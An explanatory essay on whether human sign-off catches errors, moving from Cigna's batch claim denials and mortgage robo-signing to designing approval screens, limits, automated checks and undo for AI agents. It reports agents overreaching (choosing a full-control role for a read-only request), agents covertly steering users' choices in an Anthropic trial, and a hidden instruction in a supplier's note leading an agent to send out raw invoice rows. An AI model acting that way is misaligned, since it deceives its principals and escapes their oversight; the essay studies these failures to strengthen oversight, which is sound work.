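Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the insurer Cigna did this for certain inexpensive tests and procedures. Software compared each claim with a list of diagnoses Cigna would pay for, and if the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor for denial.

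Former employees said that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One doctor said a batch of 50 took about ten seconds. Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A single doctor signed 121,000 of them.

If the former employees described the process correctly, the sign-off was a rubber stamp. The doctors would have caught no mistaken denials, because they couldn't tell them from justified ones without seeing the patient's file. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further.

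Cigna (2023) said the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays the vast majority of the claims it reviews. Denials through the process make up less than 1% of the company's claims and come after patients have been treated. Cigna added that a doctor's office can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code.

The software may well have been right most of the time. Matching codes against a list is simple, and if the list is good, a doctor has little to add. But Cigna hasn't published how many of the denials were wrong. The number of appeals is a poor measure of errors, because the company expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and many people would rather pay a few hundred dollars than argue with an insurer.

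Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna denied his claim for a $350 vitamin D test, which had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though one would have been hard to document without a test. An independent doctor then read the file and overruled Cigna, seven months after the test.

The old requirement had also protected patients by making denials expensive, whether or not doctors caught errors. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper for Cigna to pay small claims without question. Batch signing removed most of that cost. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would deny 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, probably less than an individual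 review would have cost.

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but allowed some of them to pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, according to Courthouse News. The judge rejected the idea that a plan keeps its promise of a decision by a medical director whenever a director "pushes the button". The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether the patients' account was true. Cigna (2025) denies that it broke the law and that its process is an "algorithm".

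The case was still at the evidence stage on 24 August 2026, when the two sides filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed 29 October as the deadline for the patients to ask the court's permission to represent a larger group, and the existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. Cigna had already handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

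### Sworn statements about unread files

Around 2010, American mortgage companies were foreclosing on homes in record numbers. In roughly half the states they had to go to court, where they usually proved the debt with an affidavit from an employee who swore to personal knowledge of the loan's records. Employees at several large companies signed these affidavits without looking at the records. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute in a full-time job.

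The press called this "robo-signing", but the signers were people, and they were mostly approving paperwork that colleagues and outside law firms had prepared.

Most of the foreclosures may still have been justified. In 2011, federal regulators reported on about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 companies. They found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and that only a small number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy. But the regulators didn't fully check the payment histories, so they could have missed borrowers who appeared to be behind only because the company had misrecorded their payments.

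Even if nearly every file was well prepared and correct, that does not excuse the signing, because the affidavit was supposed to show that somebody had checked the records, and nobody had. In 2012, the five largest mortgage companies agreed to a settlement with the federal government and 49 states. The settlement was worth about $25 billion and also covered other kinds of misconduct.

| | Utah warrants | Cigna denials | Foreclosure affidavits |
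|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what prepared the case | Police officers | Matching software | Company staff and law firms |
| Time per case | 3 minutes (median) | 1.2 seconds (average) | About a minute for one prolific signer |
| Did the signer look at the evidence? | Usually at least some of it | No, according to former employees | Often not |
| Who bears the loss from a wrong sign-off? | The person searched | The patient | The homeowner |

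In all three cases, someone other than the signer bears most of the loss from a mistake. The accounting firm's manager at least works for the company that will pay for a bad contract. A Cigna doctor who read every file would have cost the company money, and the benefit would have gone to patients the doctor never met. Requiring a signature doesn't change this unless somebody checks the signatures and penalises careless signers.

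### Should institutions have to prove that oversight works?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that such rules can do more harm than good. They let an agency use an algorithm that makes mistakes as long as a person oversees the results. But research shows that people do this badly, following wrong advice and sometimes overriding good advice. The safeguard therefore doesn't work, yet it makes a flawed system look acceptable. When the system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can also blame the employee who signed off, which puts that employee in Elish's moral crumple zone.

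Green warned against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to harmful algorithms, in a co-authored article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021).

Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. An agency could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review this case. For example, an agency that wanted software to flag benefit claims as fraudulent could run a trial on past claims with known outcomes and measure how often caseworkers overruled wrong flags and right ones. If the two rates were about the same, the caseworkers would be adding nothing, and the agency would have to justify the software by its accuracy alone.

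The warrant and insurance records support part of Green's argument. Under American law, prosecutors can often use evidence from an invalid warrant if the police relied on the warrant in good faith, so a judge's careless approval can make the results of an improper search usable. A former Cigna official who helped devise the denial process thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", but the company's lawyers approved it, presumably more easily because the process ended with a doctor's signature.

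The argument also depends on agencies hesitating to use a bad algorithm if they couldn't point to a human overseer. Some would hesitate, but others might use it without one. In that case, even a reviewer who catches one error in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, is better than none, provided the reviewer doesn't reject too many good decisions.

A sign-off requirement that people routinely ignore can still give victims something to enforce. Cigna's patients could base their case partly on health plans that promised a medical director would decide. The mortgage companies faced legal trouble because their employees had sworn to something false. If the rules had let a computer deny the claims and certify the debts, the same conduct might have been legal.

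Human review can also work well after a complaint, even if routine sign-off doesn't. The independent doctor in van Terheyden's case had one file, a specific objection to consider and no duty to Cigna. The GDPR and the new UK law both provide for this kind of human intervention. But few people complain, so it corrects individual mistakes without showing how many others there are.

Finally, Green's test could be biased against algorithms if agencies don't apply it to people too. The judges in Utah have never had to show how often they stop a bad warrant. If an agency must prove that a new system and its overseers work but can keep a human process without testing it, the agency may keep the worse of the two. A fair comparison would test both on the same cases.

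This is a reason to test more widely rather than stop testing. Green's demand for evidence is also easier to accept than the broader claim that people can't oversee algorithms. In the 80-person permission-prompt experiment, changing the display raised the catch rate from 45% to 76%, so an agency could fail such a trial with one design and pass with another.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI. In the EU, providers of most high-risk systems will assess their own compliance with the AI Act, and Article 14 doesn't require them to measure what share of a system's errors human reviewers catch.

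Courts could gather some of this evidence without new technology. de Figueiredo and colleagues suggest random audits in which judges review their colleagues' warrant decisions. If the auditors didn't know the original outcome and the courts kept rejected applications, the audits would give rough estimates of how many bad warrants judges approve and how many good ones they refuse. The results might surprise judges. Many of those who discussed the findings with the researchers were shocked that any review took less than a minute.

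## What makes a reviewer catch more errors?

Reviewers miss errors for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. A red border might draw a manager's attention back to an approval screen they have stopped noticing, but it won't reveal a renewal clause that the summary leaves out. Some remedies also make reviewers stricter rather than more accurate.

Researchers have tested only a few remedies on agents' work and have borrowed the rest from other settings.

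| Remedy | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer | Diet questions, and AI-written plans for writing tasks |
| Seeded errors | Visual search and airport screening; with agents, only as a way to measure reviewers |
| Warnings that change their appearance | Computer security warnings and phone app permissions |
| Accountability and bonuses | Flight simulators and mazes |
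| Explanations | Mazes, product reviews and law school admission questions |
| Evidence from an independent record | Agents' actions |
| AI assistants for reviewers | AI-written code and factual claims, and agents' web tasks |
| Warnings about unexpected terms | Privacy notices |

### Forming a view first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that make people think before they accept advice. They showed 199 online workers photos of meals and asked them to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and pick a replacement. A simulated AI suggested answers but chose the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Standard designs showed its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

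When the AI chose the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the standard designs and 48% with the forcing designs. If following the suggestion counts as approval, the catch rate rose from 36% to 52%. But many people who rejected the suggestion chose another wrong ingredient. Even with the forcing designs, people got only 27% of these questions right, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. A manager has an easier job in this respect, because they can send back a bad contract without knowing how to fix it.

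Across all the questions, the forcing designs brought no real improvement (57% of ingredients right, compared with 56%). Since they helped when the AI was wrong, they must have hurt slightly when it was right. The averages imply that accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. If the AI had been wrong on only 1 in 100 questions, the same changes in accuracy would have meant about 26 right answers lost for each one gained. These rough figures suggest that forcing is worthwhile mainly when a missed error does much more harm than a false rejection.

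People found the forcing designs more complex than the standard ones but were about as willing to use them. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chooses its approval screen by user ratings could end up with one that leads reviewers to catch fewer errors.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested the idea on AI-proposed plans for writing tasks, which are closer to an agent's work. Asking people to examine a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing their mental load. Before opening the agent's summary, the accounting firm's manager could similarly write down the longest commitment they would accept.

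Some reviewers form their own view without being told to. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked 82 student answers. The reviewers had 20 minutes, about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grade with the AI's, which they found slow and frustrating. One complained, "You still had to read everything".

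Afterwards, the reviewers said they needed a clear role, a better understanding of the AI, a way to contribute meaningfully, and contact with others doing the same work. They preferred to check only some of the answers, such as those where a student had narrowly failed or the AI was unsure. Faas and colleagues turned these needs into twelve design considerations. One example is a screen with a button for changing a grade but none for accepting it, so nobody feels obliged to regrade everything.

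That may suit grading, but without an "accept" button there may be no record of which answers anyone looked at, which makes it harder to establish who is responsible for them. Checking only the doubtful cases also misses the AI's confident mistakes, though checking a small random sample as well would catch some of them. The workshops show what reviewers want, but they don't show what makes reviewers accurate because they didn't measure how many grading errors people caught.

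### Planting known errors

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tests its airport screeners by inserting images of guns and explosives into X-rays of real bags. The screener has to identify the fake threat and call for a bag search, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the GAO.

Suppose one bag in a million contains a real weapon and the software adds a fake one to every fiftieth bag. The screener then sees a weapon, real or fake, about 20,000 times as often. People are more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, so frequent fakes should make screeners readier to report one. Screeners will probably also search more harmless bags. The software can tell them immediately when they miss a fake, while a missed real weapon may never be discovered.

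In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a suitable standard of evidence when targets became rare again. A firm might therefore do better to give reviewers a batch of cases with planted errors at the start of a shift than to spread the same number over the week.

The catch rate that seeded errors give is only an estimate. If reviewers catch 30 out of 50, or 60%, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

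0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 50) = 0.60 ± 0.14

or 46% to 74%. If they catch only 25 of the next 50, the firm can't tell whether they have got worse or had bad luck. To reduce the margin to five percentage points, it would need about 370 seeded errors. With one seed in every 50 requests, that means 18,500 requests. A company whose developers answer thousands of permission prompts a day could manage this within weeks, but a firm that signs ten contracts a year would learn very little about its manager.

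Anthropic's much larger experiment with dangerous commands, which Willison discussed, found a refusal rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results can't show which testers were consistently careful.

A seeded error needs a right answer that nobody could reasonably dispute. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which players approve or reject an agent's commands. The most divisive command displays a settings file, and 45.9% of players approved it. Some developers keep passwords in that file and others don't, so approving the command isn't always a mistake. Seeded errors also have to stay out of real work, so software must stop a planted command from running and remove a planted clause from a document before anyone signs it.

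The TSA had trouble using its own tests. GAO found that airports' results were incomplete for every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software, and that the TSA hadn't done a nationwide analysis of the results it did have. The TSA also concluded that earlier results from a separate programme, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints, were unreliable and probably overstated screeners' performance.

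In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies report the share of seeded flaws that get past both their automated monitors and their human reviewers. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that produced the paper, has run similar tests on monitors for Anthropic and OpenAI, but according to the paper, nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who handle what the monitors flag. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that such tests probably overstate how much people catch, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

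Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them after more automated filtering. A flaw planted at the start of this process might never reach a person. To measure how well the reviewers catch flaws, the company would also have to plant some in the transcripts they read.

Seeded errors can only show how reviewers handle the kinds of faults someone thought to plant. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies also record how people reviewed each piece of AI-generated work, how much AI helped them, and what defects were found later. Simply comparing defects across levels of review could mislead, because companies probably review their riskiest work most closely, and that work could also have the most defects. Choosing some work at random for closer review would solve this. But few developers keep the necessary records. In the survey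 by Wu and colleagues, only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions.

### Changing the prompt or the consequences

If people stop noticing a prompt because it always looks the same, changing its appearance should help. Anderson, Vance and colleagues also tested this and found that attention to security warnings declined much less when the warnings' appearance kept changing. In their experiment with phone apps, people who saw varied warnings also continued to heed them more than people who saw the standard ones.

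Varying a prompt's appearance takes almost no effort, but a prompt with no fixed appearance may be easier for a malicious website to imitate. Variation also helps only if reviewers can understand what they notice. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, products preview file edits but not commands. A new colour doesn't help a reviewer understand what a raw command does.

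Making reviewers answer for their decisions gives them a reason to check. In a 2000 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer automation-bias errors in a flight simulator when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability had no significant effect in the earlier experiment with airline pilots, possibly because their job already makes them feel accountable.

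What reviewers are accountable for affects how they review. A manager judged only on how quickly the queue clears has a reason to skim, while one who is blamed for every bad contract but never for turning down a good one has a reason to reject anything unusual. A 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability is most likely to make people think carefully when they learn about it before forming an opinion and don't know what their audience wants to hear. A manager who knows that the director wants the deal signed is therefore less likely to review it carefully.

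### Explanations that are easy to check

Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested explanations of an AI's answers on beer reviews, book reviews and law school admission test questions, with about 100 people in each group. When judging whether a beer review was positive, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and how confident it was were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time.

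On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as would be expected if explanations mainly persuade people to agree. The results for book reviews were better, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes. Explanations written by a person instead of software didn't significantly improve accuracy on either kind of review.

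Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that earlier explanations had failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. Their five studies, with 731 people, used mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Highlighting the AI's route made no clear difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, but in the largest mazes it led people to accept wrong exits less often. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") didn't help, because people still had to trace it through the maze.

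In a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solved mazes with an AI that suggested an exit and showed its route. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. One version turned the route blue from that point on, and nobody who saw it accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw that version. The study also found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This supports the idea that reviewers often skip checks because they don't seem worth the effort.

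These explanations always exposed the AI's mistakes, but an agent's account of its own work may not. If the agent tells its principal that the supplier "held firm", the principal can't tell from that sentence whether it is true. The maze results therefore support linking to the supplier's message more than asking the agent for a longer explanation.

### Evidence that doesn't come from the agent

An agent that prepares the options can influence what the person it acts for chooses. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their agent had been covertly assigned to favour. We can't tell how much of this was the agent's influence without knowing how often people would have chosen that option anyway. A reviewer who sees only the agent's account has little chance of noticing such influence.

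*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, which describes the 80-person experiment on permission prompts, tested a display designed to get around this problem. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy individual invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine. But separate software records the agent's actions, and the display uses that record to show that the file was built from raw invoice rows, with links to the steps that support this statement.

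People made better decisions with this display, but the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for a conventional prompt, and they found the work considerably more demanding. Over 50 prompts, that adds about 14 minutes. When a violation depended on several connected steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the display and 7 of 30 with a plain log of the same facts. A single statement may be too short to explain a chain of several files.

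The participants saw only correct statements, but a real system would have to find the violations itself. In a separate test, the software identified 107 of 120 violations. If reviewers refused 76% of the identified violations, as they did in the experiment, and none of the rest, they would stop about 68% of all violations. When its record of the agent's actions was incomplete, the software identified only 51 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, compared with 69 when the record was complete. The paper recommends testing whether people notice when a statement is wrong.

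An AI assistant can also point reviewers to likely faults. This could have helped the participants in *Looks Fine to Me*, whose general checks didn't expose the hidden defects. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to find bugs in AI-written code. People who worked with it wrote more complete critiques than people working alone. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it did this less than the model did by itself.

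How an AI assistant presents its help affects how much reviewers rely on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind gave people an assistant for checking the facts in AI-written text. People relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only search results and evidence, their trust better matched its reliability. The green tick marks in the checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested were also verdicts, and they may have made people overconfident. An assistant for contract reviewers should probably open the contract at the renewal clause instead of showing a risk score.

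### A one-page approval screen for contracts

In *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (2014), the law professors Ian Ayres and Alan Schwartz proposed that companies warn customers only about terms that are worse than the customers expect. A company would survey its customers to find out what they think the contract says, then put the worse terms in a standard warning box. Leaving out the terms people already expect would keep the box short. If the company left out a term that belonged in the box, courts wouldn't enforce it.

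When an agent negotiates a contract, its instructions already set out some of what the principal expects. For the accounting firm, a one-page approval screen might look like this, assuming that the contract runs from January to December:

| Part of the screen | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Price | $1,850 a month, or $22,200 for the first year. Your limit was $2,000 a month. |
| Departures from your instructions | You asked for no more than one year. This contract renews for three more years unless you cancel. |
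| Duties you can't easily undo | If you don't cancel by 2 October, you will owe another $66,600. |
| Alternatives the agent rejected | Another supplier offered $1,920 a month with no automatic renewal. |
| Original messages | Links to the clause on page eleven, the supplier's message proposing it and the agent's reply. |

The manager can compare the price with the rejected offer. Avoiding the renewal clause would cost $70 a month, or $840 a year, which seems reasonable for not having to remember a deadline with $66,600 at stake. The links let the manager check what the supplier said. Software other than the agent should fill in the screen from the full contract and the message log, because an agent that missed the renewal clause in its summary would probably miss it here too.

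The agent's instructions won't cover everything the firm expects. The manager may not have thought to forbid the supplier from sharing the firm's client data, for example, so the software should also compare the contract with the firm's earlier ones and with standard terms for IT support. It should show only the important differences, because nobody would read a list of 30 small ones.

This screen is untested, and some evidence about similar warnings is discouraging. In 2016, Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton tested simplified privacy notices, including a warning label, on people answering questions about their sex lives. The simpler notices had little or no effect on what people understood or were willing to disclose. The accounting firm's manager has more reason to pay attention, because they can still get the clause removed.

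## When is it better to decide in advance or let software check?

The accounting firm could approve the agent's plan before the bargaining starts, limit what the agent may agree to, have software check each step, or make bad deals easy to undo. Then it wouldn't have to rely on what its manager notices on a final approval screen.

### Approving the plan

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The number of choices in a plan could explain the whole gap, even if people read both equally closely. Suppose that each choice has the same 3% chance of drawing an objection as a single prompt. If a plan contains k such choices and the objections are independent, the share of plans that users reject is

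1 − 0.97^k

With 16 choices, that comes to 39%, and a plan for a coding task can easily contain 16 choices.

Rejecting a plan is also a mild step. The user chooses "No, keep planning" and then tells the agent what to change, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains. People have more opinions about plans than about commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used AI to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

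People can change many of an AI agent's plans without being good at spotting the bad ones, as *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) shows. In the experiment, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making payments. About half of them could edit the agent's plans, and 104 of those 121 people changed at least one. In one task, the plan combined two actions in a single step, so the agent missed a transaction. Editing raised the success rate on that task from zero to just over 10%. In the three tasks where the plan was already perfect, editing made results worse on average. In one of them, the share of correct results fell from about 92% to 78%. Current agents are far more capable, so these success rates are out of date.

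A better argument for approving plans is that early objections cause less rework. In *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026), Jiang and colleagues studied 3,553 real coding sessions. Requirements that users stated after the agent had started editing led to about twice as much rework as comparable edits without a new requirement. Errors can also be harder to trace when people notice them late. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), some people overlooked the step where an agent first went wrong because they expected it to correct itself later.

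Approving a plan might have led the accounting firm's manager to add "no automatic renewal" to the instructions. But the plan couldn't have included a clause the supplier hadn't proposed yet, so the firm would still need some check on what the agent did afterwards. Anthropic's training course *Plan mode* combines the two. An engineer revises and approves the plan, and the agent then makes the changes without asking about each one.

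Users seem to like this arrangement. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed posts by users of an agent called OpenClaw. Those who described its work as useful had exercised control before it started or reviewed the outcome afterwards. The complaints were about interruptions, such as requests to approve a step again. The posts show how people prefer to work, but not how many errors they catch that way.

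### Setting limits in advance

A firm can give its agent a spending cap, a list of approved suppliers and a list of terms it must never accept. These limits avoid the problem of reviewer fatigue, but they have to cover the right thing. A cap of $2,000 a month would have allowed the IT support contract. A cap of $24,000 on the total commitment, as the manager's instructions implied, would have blocked it, because the renewal clause raised the possible total to $88,800. To apply that cap, though, the software has to find the clause and interpret it correctly. A limit on the firm's payment card would stop the payments, but the firm would still owe the money.

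A limit on each purchase needs to be paired with a limit on total spending. Otherwise, an agent with a $20 limit per purchase can spend $1,900 by making a hundred purchases of $19.

Yan's participants, who set standing rules before supervising an assistant, mostly chose "ask" and then approved much of the overreach when it came up. Many Claude Code users instead set rules that allow too much. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules allow any command. Many others allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because the agent can write a program to do almost anything.

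Anthropic puts the first group at 5% and the second at 43%, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave it almost no limits. Otherwise, about half did.

Rules drift this way because a narrow rule stops one approval prompt, but a slightly different command produces another, and a broad rule stops them all. The user then gets no reminder to tighten it. But some of the drift may reflect justified trust. According to Cosmic, a software company that summarised Anthropic's data, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users who had run 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still paying attention.

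*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends tying each standing permission to a specific command or resource, recording it and making it easy to withdraw. It advises against unlimited permission for a whole type of operation. For riskier operations, it suggests either allowing no standing permissions or asking people to reconfirm them regularly. The accounting firm could, for example, let its agent reorder printer paper from one supplier for up to $100 a month, and have that permission expire after six months.

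Limits are also more reliable as written rules than as instructions given in conversation. If a Claude Code user tells the agent "don't push", meaning don't send changes to the shared code, the automated check will block such actions. But Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation, so it recommends a written "deny" rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

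### How an automated check works

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, except very broad ones. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder, because the user can review and reverse those edits later. Nearly everything else goes to a checking model, Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

Anthropic built the check in two stages. A quick first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. Actions it flags get a slower second pass, in which the model reasons before deciding. In tests of an earlier version, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second reduced that to 0.4%. But adding the second pass also raised the share of real overreach that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for that version could plausibly have been between about 9% and 30%.

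The checking model receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic wanted it to "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". This avoids the accounting manager's problem of depending on the agent's own summary, and it keeps instructions hidden in a web page from reaching the check directly. But if a user asks the agent to cancel a job without naming it, the checking model lacks the context to determine how the agent chose which job to cancel.

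When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run. Some requests always go to a person, including those the user has marked "ask" and those from tools whose makers require the user's consent.

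In an example from Anthropic, an employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full control over the whole account. The software check flagged the mismatch. A person who saw only the role's name might well have approved it.

### Does it prevent more harm in real use?

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real coding sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant harm about as serious as deleting records from a live database.

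At that level or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Unlike the experiment with 1,053 testers, this evidence comes from real work, but it shows less clearly what caused the difference because Anthropic didn't assign sessions to the two modes at random. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so the people who chose it may have had different habits or given the agent safer tasks. The grading model could also have made mistakes that favoured one mode.

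The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 automatic ones. The same percentages would then give 63 seriously harmful manual sessions and 72 automatic ones, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic hasn't published the numbers needed to rule this out.

Automated checks still miss some dangerous actions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed most of the overreach. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, and changes made after Apollo Research tested it with artificial attacks cut the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%.

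The checking model may also make the same mistakes as the agent, such as misunderstanding what a command will do, because both are usually Claude models with similar training. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Making mistakes cheap to undo

A firm that can cheaply reverse a bad deal has less need to catch it beforehand. Let q be the chance that a fault comes to light while the firm can still undo the deal, u the cost of undoing it, and L the loss if the deal stands. A bad deal then costs, on average,

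q × u + (1 − q) × L

Suppose an agent orders the wrong office supplies. Someone notices on delivery 80% of the time, a return costs $5, and an unnoticed mistake costs $60. A wrong order then costs $16 on average.

A cancellation period works well for office supplies because people see what arrives. It wouldn't have helped much with the IT support contract, since nobody would have noticed the renewal clause within fourteen days. The firm would have been better off with the right to leave at any time on a month's notice. Even if it had discovered the clause in the thirteenth month, leaving would have cost about $1,850 rather than $66,600.

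Software can make some actions easier to reverse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a log with an "undo" button for each reversible action, regular backups of the work, and trial runs that show what would change. Nobody can unsend an email that someone has read, but holding emails and payments for an hour would give the user time to stop them.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes by how far people can recover from them, and by default asks a person to approve those in the three classes that are hardest to undo. It also shows that the word "undo" can be misleading. Restoring an old copy of a file can erase a colleague's later work, and deleting a public message doesn't make its readers forget it. Many agents can't reverse much of what they do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the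 rarest capability it looked for, and the ability to undo outside effects such as payments was rarer still.

Another design weighs reversibility against how much an action could affect. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes an agent that repairs failing computer systems. It scores each possible repair as

1 − b × (1 − r)

where r is how easily the firm could undo the repair, from 0 to 1, and b is how much of the system it could disrupt, as a share of the most disruptive option available. Repairs that score at least 0.6 run automatically, and the rest go to a person. Restoring earlier settings has an r of 0.90, so it always passes. Restarting a service has an r of 0.10 and passes only if b is below about 44%.

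The weak point is that b is relative, so a restart that would cut off thousands of customers could run without approval if another option would cut off three times as many. A firm would do better to add a fixed limit on how many customers an unapproved repair may affect.

### Where should ten hours of review go?

A larger firm might have an agent that makes 400 small purchases and signs four service contracts a week. Checking everything once would take 26 hours, but the firm's reviewers have only ten.

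| | Small purchases | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Number per week | 400 | 4 |
| Time to check one | 3 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Share that are bad | 2% | 5% |
| Average cost of a bad one | $16, after returns | $20,000 |
| Share of bad ones a reviewer catches | 50% | 50% |
| Loss prevented per hour of checking | $3.20 | $333 |

An hour spent on contracts prevents about a hundred times as much loss as an hour spent on small purchases. Reading all four contracts takes six hours. Suppose a second reader would catch 30% of the faults the first one missed. That would still prevent $100 of losses per hour, so the firm should have a second person read two of the contracts, which takes three more hours. The last hour could go to checking a random sample of 20 small purchases.

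| How the firm spends ten hours | Average loss prevented per week |
|---|---|
| Small purchases only | $32 |
| Everything in the order it arrives | About $790 |
| Contracts first, two of them twice, plus a random sample | About $2,300 |

Reviewing the sample of small purchases prevents only about $3 of losses, but checking even 20 a week can reveal a sharp rise in bad ones. If the share of bad purchases rose from 2% to 20%, the chance that the reviewer finds two or more in a week would rise from under 2% to about 61%.

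Random samples can also show roughly how many faults get past an automated check. If a reviewer examines n random deals that the check has approved and finds no fault, the firm can be about 95% confident that the share of bad deals is below

3 ÷ (n × d)

where d is the reviewer's catch rate. After 300 clean deals, the limit is 1% for a perfect reviewer but 2% for one who catches half the faults. The firm can estimate d with seeded errors. The sample has to be random, because reviewers who choose what looks suspicious learn little about the deals that look fine.

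A firm should read every contract that could do serious damage and sample the rest. A random sample alone isn't enough for rare and very costly deals, because a firm that signs four contracts a week and samples one in twenty would read only about ten a year.

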